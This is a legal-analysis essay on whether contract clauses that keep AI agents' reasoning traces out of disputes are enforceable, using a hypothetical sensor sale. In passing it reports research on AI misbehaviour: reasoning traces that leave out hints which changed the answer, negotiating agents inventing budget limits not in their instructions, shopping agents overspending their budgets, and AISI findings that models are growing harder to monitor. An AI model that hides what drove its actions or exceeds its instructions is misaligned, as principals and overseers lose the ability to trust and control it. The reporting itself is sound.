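# Contract Clauses That Exclude AI Agents' Reasoning Records: Enforceability and Effects on Oversight

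## What do AI agents record, and how do the records reach a court?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that can act as well as produce text. It can search a supplier's catalogue, query a database, exchange messages with another program and place an order. Some companies now let agents negotiate and close purchases for them. The person or company an agent acts for is its principal, the same term the law uses for human agents. A software agent tends to leave a longer written record than a human buyer, and some of that record reads like a running explanation of why the agent agreed to a term. If the deal goes wrong, each side's lawyers will want to see the other side's records.

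*Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, a June 2026 paper by the contracts scholar David Hoffman, sketches a contract clause that would keep AI agents' reasoning records out of disputes about what the contract means. Whether a court would enforce the clause, and how the clause would affect record-keeping, depends a good deal on what the records are and who has them.

In a hypothetical deal, a buyer's agent orders 10,000 sensors from a supplier's agent on 5 October at $40 each, $400,000 in all. The contract requires "delivery by end of quarter", but the buyer's quarter ends on 31 October and the supplier's on 31 December. The supplier's agent produces a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action (engineers also call it the chain of thought). In version one, the trace lists both readings of "end of quarter", and the agent closes the deal without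 mentioning the ambiguity. In version two, the supplier also warrants in the contract that all 10,000 units are in stock, but the trace records only 4,000.

### What the purchase leaves behind

The records start before the two agents make contact. Someone at the buyer instructs its agent to find 10,000 sensors at an acceptable price by a certain date. The company that built the agent has usually added standing instructions, known as a system prompt. The buyer also authorises the agent to spend money within limits, in a document that Hoffman calls an intent mandate. Each time the agent looks something up or sends an offer, it makes a tool call, and the software can log both the request and the response. The agents' messages to each other form another record. The final record is the signed order, which contains the quantity, the price and the phrase about the quarter. The model writes its reasoning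 trace before and between these steps.

Hoffman divides these records into two kinds. A provenance record covers what the agent was told, what it had authority to do, which tools it called and what it committed to, with timestamps and signatures. Payment and infrastructure companies have spent the past year building tools to secure this record, and Hoffman thinks they have nearly solved the problem. A "fidelity record" would be a trustworthy account of why the agent did what it did. Hoffman doubts that most of today's models produce one. Anyone can save a reasoning trace, but the trace may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what drove the agent's output.

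The two versions of the sensor deal differ in whether other records could substitute for the reasoning trace. In the second version, the figure of 4,000 units most likely came from a query to the supplier's stock database. If so, the tool log also contains it, and the buyer could prove the shortage without the trace. In the first version, nothing in the instructions, the tool calls or the order would show that the supplier's agent had generated both readings of the delivery date.

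Provenance records are also incomplete. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a set of training exercises for people who handle electronic evidence, includes a model essay about an agent that retrieves 400 passages, discards 380, calls three tools and retries one of them. The log records almost none of this. Engineers decide in advance whether to keep logs for 30 days or 400, whether to record every request or one in 100, whether to store a prompt or only a hash of it (a short fingerprint that can't be turned back into the text), and whether to note which version of the model answered. They mostly make these choices to save money and find bugs, as the mock cross-examination printed after the essay points out, so the essay goes too far when it calls a log the first draft of its operator's defence. The buyer's lawyer should still ask for the supplier's logging settings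 along with the logs.

### Who holds what

Up to three companies on each side may hold part of the record. The buyer has its own instruction and a copy of the order. If it rents its agent from a software firm, that firm (the deploying company) has the system prompt and the tool logs. The model provider, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, runs the model, so it receives the prompts and any tool results that the deploying company's software sends back to the model. How long the provider keeps them depends on the contract and the settings.

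Unlike an agent's other records, the reasoning trace is generally hidden from the customer who pays for it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model. On Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, the summary is off by default, and its field is empty unless the customer asks for it. If a developer instead asks the model to write out its reasoning in its ordinary answer, the request may be refused.

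The customer receives the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy attached to each block. The customer's software passes this copy back unchanged on the next turn, and Anthropic's server decrypts it so that the model can continue from where it stopped. A supplier could store these blocks but could not read them. Giving them to the buyer would help little, because for several of the newest models Anthropic accepts the blocks only from the account that produced them or from one linked to it.

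The other two large American providers work in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* (June 2026 version, for GPT-5.5), developers can see how many tokens (chunks of text) the model used for reasoning and can request a summary, but cannot see the raw text. Customers who have OpenAI store nothing can request encrypted reasoning to pass along between turns. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the service offers "thought summaries", which Google's *Gemini thinking* describes as summarised versions of the model's raw thoughts. The Google Cloud guide refers at one point to viewing the "full thinking process" in Agent Studio, Google's console for building agents, but its instructions for the relevant panel describe a summary.

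By contrast, a supplier that ran its sales agent on one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which companies can download and run themselves, could keep every line of the agent's reasoning. These models put their reasoning into a separate stream of readable text, as the August 2026 blog post *What is reasoning* illustrates.

So "the trace" in the sensor deal might be a complete text on the supplier's server, another model's summary of that text, or a file that only the provider can open, depending on which model the supplier chose and which settings its developers left unchanged. A summary could easily omit a passing remark about the meaning of "quarter". In this example, the remark survives in readable form.

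### Discovery, admissibility and weight

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant material before trial, in a stage called discovery. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the material must bear on a claim or defence, and the effort of producing it must be proportionate to the needs of the case. Rule 34 covers whatever a party has in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include files on someone else's server. Admissibility is a separate, later question about whether the judge or jury may consider the material. If they may, they decide how much weight to give it. A supplier might have to hand over its agent's trace, and the judge might admit it, but the jury might still decide that it proves very little.

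A supplier that holds only an encrypted trace possesses a file it cannot read, and it may or may not "control" the readable version at its provider. Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting To Define What “AI Discovery” Means* (2025), a law firm's briefing, points out that a customer's contract with its AI vendor can affect what the customer obtains. To have a log admitted, a party must also authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the party do this by proving that a process or system produces accurate results. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first court order to directly test whether an agent's log meets this requirement.

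### Courts already order AI logs produced

Discovery itself is more settled, and the largest example comes from the copyright suits by the New York Times and other news publishers against OpenAI. On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that Wang refused in early December to reconsider. She also rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the conversations that involved the publishers and produce only those. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the cap of 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and an existing protective order addressed concerns about users' privacy.

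A few months earlier in the same litigation, on 19 September 2025, the court refused OpenAI's request for the prompts and outputs from the New York Times's own internal AI tool. According to Arnold & Porter, the court found the material irrelevant to the core copyright questions, and thought the burden of reviewing tens of thousands of entries would in any case outweigh what the review might yield. The same rules governed the twenty million logs that were produced, and the outcomes differed because those logs bore more closely on the dispute.

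Both rulings concerned conversations between people and chatbots, not reasoning traces or agents that had closed a deal. Still, Rule 26 would probably treat a trace the same way once somebody has a readable copy.

A party can also resist discovery by claiming attorney-client privilege or work-product protection. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two US federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether these protections extend to what people type into chatbots.

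In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) gave the government access to about 31 documents that recorded Bradley Heppner's exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about possible defences. Heppner, a company executive, had been charged in New York with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and FBI agents seized the documents when they searched his home. Attorney-client privilege did not apply because Claude is not a lawyer. Anthropic had also told users in its privacy policy that it might share their data with third parties, including regulators, so Heppner could not expect confidentiality. Work-product protection did not apply because no lawyer had asked for the documents. Rakoff added that privilege might have applied if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude.

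Sohyon Warner, who was suing an employer in Michigan without a lawyer, used ChatGPT to work on her case, and the defendants demanded everything about that use. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) denied their motion because they had filed it after the discovery deadline. He held in the alternative that the material was Warner's work product, and was irrelevant or at best out of proportion to the case. He rejected the defendants' argument that Warner had given up any protection by sharing her thinking with ChatGPT. Chatbots, he wrote, "are tools, not persons", and a litigant loses work-product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

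Lawyers disagree about whether these decisions conflict. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) calls them consistent because both judges applied old principles to different facts. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) describes the Michigan ruling on work product as the opposite of the New York one, which seems more accurate. Rakoff held that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and declined to follow an earlier New York decision that had protected a party's own material. Patti relied on the text of the civil rule, which covers documents prepared "by another party or its representative". A litigant without a lawyer would find it easier to claim work-product protection under Patti's reading than under Rakoff's.

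The disagreement hardly matters for the sensor deal. Both protections are for people seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit, and on 5 October the supplier's agent was only selling sensors. Patti made the same distinction elsewhere in the order, protecting two of the employer's internal investigation reports because they were prepared in anticipation of litigation and not in the ordinary course of business.

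The supplier's remaining objections are relevance and proportionality. On proportionality, the logs of a single sale are a small request compared with 20 million conversations. On relevance, the trace in version two bears directly on whether the supplier's warranty was false and what the supplier's side had on record when it gave the warranty. The supplier has a better argument in version one, because a court might hold that the meaning of "end of quarter" does not depend on anything inside the agent. But the threshold for relevance in discovery is low, and without a contract term to the contrary, the supplier should expect to hand over the trace in both versions.

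## What would a clause excluding the records say?

A contract term might change that expectation. Hoffman, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, drafted one in the second footnote of the June post and introduced it with the words "Maybe something like". It is a scholar's sketch, with square brackets where the parties would put the name of their order document. It is an exclusion clause in the sense that it shuts out evidence. (In English law the phrase usually means a term that excludes liability.)

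The post calls the idea "a merger clause for agentic agents", but the six subsections of its sketch, (a) to (f), combine four devices. The sketch begins with a merger clause, which states that the written contract is the whole agreement. It adds a promise not to rely on agents' explanations, a waiver of the right to obtain and use certain evidence, and an instruction about how much weight that evidence should get. Courts apply different rules to each, so a court could refuse to enforce one and still enforce the others.

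### The signed order is the whole agreement

Subsection (a) is the merger clause. The contract, the order and the schedules replace all earlier understandings and negotiations, including any between "agents, models, or automated systems". If the supplier's agent offered free shipping in a message and the signed order leaves it out, the buyer doesn't get free shipping.

Subsection (b) applies the same idea to material inside each side's own systems, so prompts, configurations, logs and reasoning traces are not terms of the contract. The buyer could not argue that its private instruction to its agent to get the sensors by 31 October had become a term.

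The document in the square brackets is an "Order/Cart Mandate". The term "Cart Mandate" comes from Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for purchases that agents make. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a Cart Mandate confirms the specific purchase, either because the user approved it or because the agent acted within its intent mandate. AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, calls it a Checkout Mandate. If no human is present at the sale, the buyer signs a set of limits in advance, the seller signs the checkout, and the buyer's agent signs a final mandate containing a hash of that checkout. If anyone later alters the order, it will no longer match the hash.

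For the sensor deal, those signatures would prove that both sides agreed to "delivery by end of quarter", but not what the phrase means. The merger clause would not settle the meaning either, because American courts often consider outside evidence to interpret an ambiguous term even when the contract has a merger clause. So (a) and (b) alone would probably not keep the supplier's trace out of version one.

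### No reliance on explanations

In an ordinary non-reliance clause, a party states that it did not rely on statements outside the contract, which makes it harder to sue over them later. Under subsection (c), which is narrower, each party promises that it has not relied, and will not rely, on any account of why either side's agent proposed or accepted a term. The parties also agree that such an account "may not reflect any actual basis" for the agent's conduct, and they waive any claim based on its content.

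The promise also covers explanations an agent gives long after the sale. In March, a lawyer could ask the supplier's agent why it agreed to the delivery term the previous October. As Hoffman points out, the agent would compose a new answer rather than recall its reasons, and it might give a different answer the next day.

Subsection (c) does not seem to cover false statements about the goods. Suppose the supplier's agent had written to the buyer's agent that all 10,000 sensors were in the warehouse. That message does not explain why an agent accepted a term, so the buyer has not promised that it did not rely on it. A supplier that wanted protection against claims over such messages would also need a conventional non-reliance clause, and courts differ on when they enforce those.

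### The evidence waiver and its exceptions

Subsection (d) makes the signed order "conclusive evidence of the terms agreed". Each party then gives up the right to demand, compel or introduce agent prompts, configurations, reasoning traces, model internals and "deliberative logs". The waiver covers both discovery and admissibility as far as the law and the tribunal's rules permit, though how far they permit it is a difficult question. It also applies to a party's own records, so a large supplier could not show the judge only the passages of its agent's trace that favoured its reading.

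The waiver, however, applies only when someone wants to use the material to vary, supplement or interpret the contract's terms. Hoffman's post lists other disputes in which an agent's reasons could matter, such as whether a party performed in good faith or broke the contract wilfully. In those disputes (d) would not apply, and a party resisting the evidence would have to rely on the promise about explanations in (c). The clause's heading, "Agent Reasoning Not Relevant or Admissible", is therefore broader than its text.

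The list of excluded material is also uneven. It does not include the messages the two agents exchanged, so a court could presumably still read those to interpret the order. A log of a stock query might or might not count as "deliberative". The list includes prompts, although they belong to the more trustworthy provenance record.

Subsection (e) then lifts both (c) and (d) to the extent that a party offers the material for one of five purposes:

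- to prove fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or that a party deliberately made its agent create or hide a record;
- to authenticate the order, or to establish whether it is the genuine and complete record of the sale;
- to settle a dispute about whether an agent stayed within the authority its principal gave it;
- to resolve a claim that the contract is void or voidable on grounds that the law does not let parties waive, such as illegality, incapacity or unconscionability (roughly, gross unfairness);
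- to comply with a discovery obligation, subpoena or order that the court declines to limit.

Consumer law has an example of a ground that parties can't waive. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have adopted, an individual may be able to cancel an automated purchase made in error if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, companies cannot use contract terms to get around this rule. The rule protects individuals, so it would not help a company buying sensors. The exceptions do not include mistake in general, although Hoffman's post names it as an issue that might depend on what a party knew when it made the contract.

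If the buyer requested the trace, the supplier would object and point to the waiver. A judge who refused to honour the waiver would order production, and the clause's exception for court orders would let the supplier comply without breaking the contract.

The exceptions help only if the records exist. Under (e) the material will "remain discoverable and admissible", but none of the six subsections requires either side to create or save it. A supplier could leave its model's reasoning summaries switched off and delete its tool logs after 30 days without breaching the clause, though it might breach the general law on preserving evidence. A buyer who later alleged fraud would then have a right to see records that did not exist. The payment protocol, AP2, would not supply them, because retention and retrieval of the signed mandates are outside its scope and the mandates contain no reasoning.

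Subsection (f) is a fallback that keeps the first three subsections in force if a court strikes down any part of (d). It also says the parties intend agents' records to get "no weight" in interpreting the contract, even if a tribunal admits them. In court, this sentence is closer to a request than a rule, but an arbitrator might take it more seriously because an arbitrator's powers come from the parties' agreement.

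### Version one under the clause

Suppose the supplier delivers the sensors on 20 December. The buyer considers them seven weeks late and asks for the supplier's trace, hoping to show that the supplier's side knew "end of quarter" could mean 31 October.

The promise about explanations in (c) may not apply, because the relevant passage lists two readings of a phrase without explaining why the agent accepted it. The waiver in (d) clearly applies, because the buyer wants to use a reasoning trace to interpret a term. It also prevents the buyer from using its own prompt for that purpose, even if an employee had typed "must arrive by 31 October" into it.

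The buyer would next look through the exceptions. The fraud exception would require it to argue that the supplier's agent committed fraud by staying silent about an ambiguity, which is much harder than pointing to a false statement. Nobody disputes that the order is genuine. The authority exception is more promising, since the buyer could claim that it never authorised its agent to accept delivery in December. That argument would let in the buyer's prompt, but only on the question of authority, and it would not let in the supplier's trace. And if the buyer's agent had no power to make the deal, the buyer may escape the contract, but it can't collect the damages it wants for late delivery.

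If the judge enforces the waiver, the court has to interpret the phrase using the order, the agents' messages, any earlier dealings between the companies and the customs of the trade. Either side could still win, but the buyer can't use the only record showing that the supplier's agent had detected the ambiguity before the sale.

### Is anyone using such a clause?

No such clause has turned up in published company terms, in the agent-payment protocols or in the new standard for agents' contracts that the American Arbitration Association supports. This is only weak evidence that companies don't use them, because most commercial contracts never become public.

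The contracts that become public suggest that drafters have barely begun to address AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) covers more than 670 publicly filed technology service and development agreements signed since the beginning of 2023. It reports that AI-specific considerations are "rarely appearing" in them, even though the lawyers who write such agreements are the ones most likely to need AI terms. The law firm Taft's *The Expanding Prevalence of AI Clauses in Contracts* describes AI clauses as increasingly common, but the clauses it discusses are representations and warranties, in which a party vouches for facts. Both accounts could be right if AI clauses are becoming more common but are still rare.

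Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that all four shift risk to users through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and caps on liability. Greenwood reports no term that keeps reasoning records out of court, but the survey was about whether providers accept duties of loyalty to their users. Such a term would also bind the provider and its customer, whereas Hoffman's clause would bind the buyer and the supplier.

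The arbitration association's standard comes closer. In June 2026 the association and Integra Ledger, a company, launched the Legal Context Protocol, with Google and IBM among the contributors. According to AAA-ICDR's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the software takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the terms of a sale and attaches it to the payment, so that either side can later prove which terms applied. The parties choose the terms, so a supplier could use the protocol to publish Hoffman's clause, but the protocol does not include one. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* does share some of his reasoning. It says that the signed record "substitutes structural certainty for psychological inquiry", while leaving disputes about an agent's authority to ordinary law.

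Much of the current advice to companies is to keep more records. The Future of Privacy Forum describes action logs that capture the "what, when, and why" of an agent's decisions, partly because they could help show that a user authorised a purchase. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), guidance from the law firm Goodwin, recommends keeping a retrievable record of what the customer reviewed and approved, and under what conditions.

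Some buyers want to see the intermediate steps too. A June 2026 draft of the US government's contract clause for AI purchases required "intermediate-step disclosure". CGP, which represents federal contractors, objected to the amount required in its *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), arguing that companies using someone else's model can't compel the provider to disclose so much. The final version took effect on 19 October, covers agentic systems and overrides the contractor's own terms where they conflict, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A company selling AI to the government therefore could not use an exclusion clause in its standard terms to avoid the government's requirements.

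Even so, exclusion clauses could spread quickly if a large platform adopted one. Lawyers use the term private ordering for rules that parties set by contract instead of leaving them to legislatures or courts, but on big platforms the platform effectively sets the rules alone. FBT Gibbons' *What Epic Reveals About Agentic Commerce* gives the example of a small merchant who depends on Amazon's software interface for sellers and probably can't negotiate Amazon's terms or afford to leave. A commenter on Hoffman's post predicts that boilerplate like the sketch is the most likely outcome.

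### The commercial case for exclusion

Cost is the most obvious reason to want the clause. If the sensor dispute depended on the agents' records, engineers would have to retrieve them, lawyers would have to read them, and each side might hire an expert to explain what a reasoning trace is. On a $400,000 order, that work could cost much of the amount in dispute. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises an April 2026 paper in which Hoffman and Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive, warn that leaving agents' disputes to existing legal doctrines will probably make outcomes "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable". The association makes money by resolving disputes outside court, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the concern about cost is reasonable.

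Predictability matters more as the number of deals grows. Suppose the supplier's agent closes 5,000 orders with the same wording. A language model can write different reasoning each time it handles the same request, so each order could have a different trace. If courts used the traces to interpret the orders, "end of quarter" might mean October in one order and December in another. A supplier that knows a court will look only at the signed order, the messages and trade customs can set one delivery schedule and one price.

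The drafters' best argument is that the reasoning text may not explain the agent's decision. Hoffman cites Anthropic's 2025 finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, acknowledged planted hints only about a quarter of the time when those hints had changed its answer. A juror could easily read the sensor trace as an admission that the supplier had noticed the ambiguity and kept quiet. But the model might list alternative readings of almost any phrase, and the passage might have had no effect on its decision to close the deal. Similarly, one of the principles behind the payment protocol AP2 is that trust cannot rest only on interpreting a model's "ambiguous, probabilistic outputs".

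Companies also have secrets to protect. A buyer's prompt may contain the highest price it would pay, and a supplier's configuration may contain the lowest it would accept. Ward and Smith's *Contract Architecture*, a law firm's drafting advice, recommends treating data about a company's interactions with a model as confidential because it may reveal strategic intent. Secrecy is a weaker reason for exclusion, since a confidentiality term or a protective order can keep such material from competitors while letting the judge see it.

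The case for exclusion is therefore strongest for reasoning traces and considerably weaker for prompts. Anyone can understand an employee's instruction that the sensors must arrive by 31 October without a theory of machine reasoning, yet the waiver excludes that instruction along with the trace. The waiver may also save less money than it appears to, because a buyer with a lot at stake will probably allege fraud or dispute the agent's authority, and the parties will then spend money arguing about which exception applies.

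Better drafting would be cheaper than either outcome. If the order had given a calendar date, the sensor dispute would not have arisen. Human negotiators often don't notice an ambiguity until it causes trouble, but in version one the supplier's agent had written out both readings before it closed the deal. Under the clause, the supplier would have little reason to instruct its agent to raise such problems with the other side.

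## Would the records help a court decide a contract dispute?

How much the buyer loses by giving up the supplier's trace depends on what a court would have done with it. The court might consider what happened inside the agent irrelevant, in which case the clause only saves both sides from arguing over the trace. Or it might want to know what the agent had noticed but find the trace too unreliable to help. Supporters of exclusion can make either argument, and each holds in some disputes but not others.

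### Do private thoughts matter in contract law?

In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, Zehmer signed an agreement over drinks to sell his farm to Lucy, and later insisted that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Under this rule, which lawyers call the objective theory of contract, people make contracts by giving outward signs of agreement. Oliver Wendell Holmes had already written that a contract depends on the parties "having said the same thing", whether or not they meant the same thing.

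Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, apply the theory to AI. They argue that contract law uses intent to separate promises that courts enforce from talk that they don't, and that judges have always inferred it from outward signs. In their view, intent in law has never described anyone's inner state, so a program without a mind can commit its principal. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the federal E-SIGN Act already recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make with each other without human review, and Gervais and Nay find the necessary intention in the company's decision to use the system. A company that tells its agent to "negotiate the best available terms" takes the risk of what the agent does, as it would with an employee.

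One of Gervais and Nay's experiments suggests that the supplier's trace could matter in some disputes, even though the buyer's agent saw only the messages and the order. They ran 100 negotiations over a software licence between two agents, one told to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. Every session ended in agreement, but the agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay take this as a reason to hold principals responsible, which seems right. However, nobody could have detected an invented budget ceiling from the messages alone. The researchers could because they had the agents' instructions, and a court would need those instructions too.

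Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, thinks the objective theory cannot be literally true. In the central example, as Hoffman retells it in *Agentic...Zombies?*, two language models with no connection to anyone's plans exchange messages. One offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and the other accepts. An onlooker would see an agreement, so the theory implies that courts should enforce it. Toomey finds this absurd because nobody meant anything by the words, and because the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who relied on a promise, all concern people.

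Toomey prefers an explanation from the late legal scholar Larry Solan, that courts want to enforce what people actually agreed to and look at outward signs because those are the best evidence of it. On this view, Zehmer lost because the court had no reason to trust a seller who said afterward that the sale was a joke.

Toomey's argument supports admitting the employee's typed instruction ("must arrive by 31 October") much more clearly than it supports admitting the trace. If outward signs are only evidence of what a person meant, courts ought to welcome better evidence, which would help the buyer. But Toomey also holds that a language model has no mental states, so its trace can't directly reveal what any person meant.

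Hoffman agrees with most of Toomey's theory but thinks the example is too easy. In real disputes, companies have deployed the agents and suppliers have shipped goods in reliance on the deal. If "my agent did it, not me" became a defence, companies would use agents more aggressively and disclaim more of the agents' actions. He also points out that even *Lucy* includes a subjective test, which requires the person enforcing the contract to have actually believed in it. Hoffman teaches that Lucy may have failed this test, since he brought liquor and a witness and offered $5 to seal the deal.

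Some of the disagreement is over what "objective theory of contract" means. Cohen's *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault* counts four theories under that name, including Toomey's evidentiary version. Gervais and Nay defend another, in which the outward signs themselves make the agreement.

Hoffman's position fits American law best, mainly because it separates whether a company is bound at all from what it is bound to do. The first question usually depends on outward signs. The second can be harder to answer, because those signs may fit two different obligations equally well.

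### When the words have two meanings

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of contract law that American judges often follow. Under its rule, if parties A and B attach different meanings to the same term, A's meaning prevails if B knew or had reason to know of it and A neither knew nor had reason to know of B's. If neither party is more at fault, neither meaning binds, and there may be no contract.

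The classic example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case. A buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay. The buyer meant the one that left in October, the seller meant the one that left in December, and the buyer refused the December cotton. The court ruled for the buyer, and lawyers usually explain the result by saying that the two sides had never agreed on a ship.

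The sensor dispute has the same structure and involves the same months. Hoffman suggests that such cases, rare among human traders, could become common among agents. Two agents that close one deal overnight may have no earlier dealings or shared usage from which a judge could work out what "quarter" meant.

In version one, the trace could help a court decide this kind of dispute for one side, because it records both readings of "end of quarter". If the court treats the supplier as having known both readings, and the buyer had no reason to expect a December deadline, the buyer's reading might prevail. The supplier could reply that knowing the phrase could mean October does not amount to knowing that this buyer meant October. It could also argue that a buyer whose quarter ends on 31 October should realise that many companies follow the calendar year.

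The second reply is stronger, and the supplier can make it without the reasoning trace. Judges decide what a party had reason to know by considering what a sensible trader would have realised from the order, the messages and the customs of the trade. The trace would help the buyer much more if it contained something like "the buyer's financial year suggests October, but asking might lose the sale".

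Courts may also have a substitute for the agents' records. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked readers to predict them from the rest of the text. Lay readers were right about half the time, which is twice the rate expected by chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat such predictions as ordinary evidence, which the other side can contest.

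Researchers can test this method on contracts whose terms they already know, which is a great advantage. In this dispute, the method would probably favour the supplier, because a calendar quarter is the more common meaning. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal but only about 60% of the time when it was unusual, and this buyer needs an unusual reading. The experiment also used terms that both sides had agreed on. If the buyer meant October and the supplier meant December, there is no agreement to recover.

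### Whose knowledge counts when software trades?

Knowledge also matters when one side makes a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* describes a Singapore common-law rule under which a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to trades that no human had watched.

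Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with automated software. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, a technical fault cut the exchange off from outside price data. B2C2's software switched to a fallback price that its programmer had set in advance. The fault also triggered forced sales from other traders' accounts at the best price available on the platform, which was B2C2's. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, in B2C2's favour. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

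Quoine argued that human traders would have noticed the mistake, and that the court should therefore treat the software as a legal agent and attribute its "knowledge" to B2C2. The judges refused because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs. They looked instead at what B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had known.

According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the software's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of that mistake. The trial court had considered only his state of mind when he wrote the software, but the Court of Appeal extended the period up to the moment each contract was made.

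B2C2 won, and a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades, according to Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). Asia Law Network explains that the court found no actual knowledge on B2C2's side. The court also thought the traders were mistaken about how the platform worked, and that kind of mistake does not undo a contract.

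Boonen could explain why he had chosen a particular fallback price, and anyone could check his explanation against the code. After the trial court's decision, the law firm Kingsley Napley observed that the arguments might have been much harder to resolve if the computer had chosen the price limits itself. A sales agent built on a language model raises roughly the same difficulty, because nobody at the supplier decided how to handle the phrase "end of quarter". An employee told the agent to sell sensors, a software firm wrote its standing instructions, and a model provider trained the underlying model without knowing that the sale would happen.

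If a court followed *Quoine* literally and looked for a human who knew of the mistake, it would find nobody. That seems a bad rule, because a company could avoid knowing about the other side's mistakes by leaving its sales to a model. The court could instead attribute the agent's information to its principal, as agency law generally does with what a human agent learns on the job. Quoine argued for this and lost because B2C2's software was deterministic, but that reason doesn't apply to a language model. If courts do attribute the agent's information to its principal, the trace becomes an obvious place to look for what the agent knew.

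Gilbert + Tobin describe two ways to avoid examining an agent's internal workings. The first treats a company that deploys an agent as making an open offer to contract on whatever terms the agent proposes. Oliver favours this approach partly because working out what a program believed would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive. It explains why the company is bound, but is less helpful when the other side has made an obvious mistake.

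The second comes from a model law by the UN Commission on International Trade Law. It would release a company from an action by its system that the company could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. The rule would help a General Motors dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a new car for a dollar, another of Gilbert + Tobin's examples. It would do little for the sensor buyer, because a company could reasonably expect an ambiguous delivery date in a contract.

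### Good faith, authority and fraud

Good faith requires a party to perform honestly. Suppose the supplier's agent diverts the buyer's sensors to a customer who pays more, and tells the buyer that the factory is running late. Whether this was honest depends on the real reason for the delay. The trace might show that reason, but the stock log and the other customer's order would be better evidence. Judges may also want to know what a party understood about the circumstances when it signed, for example if it later asks to be excused from performing because of an unforeseen event.

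Disputes about authority depend mainly on provenance records. Gilbert + Tobin cite a study in which shopping agents paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget for a phone about 10% of the time. To prove such an overpayment, the user needs the instruction and the receipt. Agency law gives some weight to what an agent reasonably believed its instructions allowed, but a judge can usually decide what was reasonable by reading the instructions.

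Fraud requires proof that someone knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and in version two the 4,000-unit figure is directly relevant to that.

For most of these questions, a court needs to know what information the agent had. It less often needs to know why the agent acted on that information. This matters because the research on reasoning traces casts more doubt on the recorded reasons than on the recorded information.

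### How much do the traces leave out?

The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 experiment with planted hints, which Hoffman cites. The researchers looked only at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer, so they knew it had influenced the model. About three quarters of the reasoning traces in those cases did not mention the hint.

These are errors of omission, and they would seriously weaken a supplier's argument that, because the October reading does not appear in the trace, its agent overlooked it. The buyer in version one relies instead on words that are in the trace, and the experiment does not show how often a model writes down a consideration that had no effect on what it did.

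Newer models seem to be getting harder to monitor. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its latest results on monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

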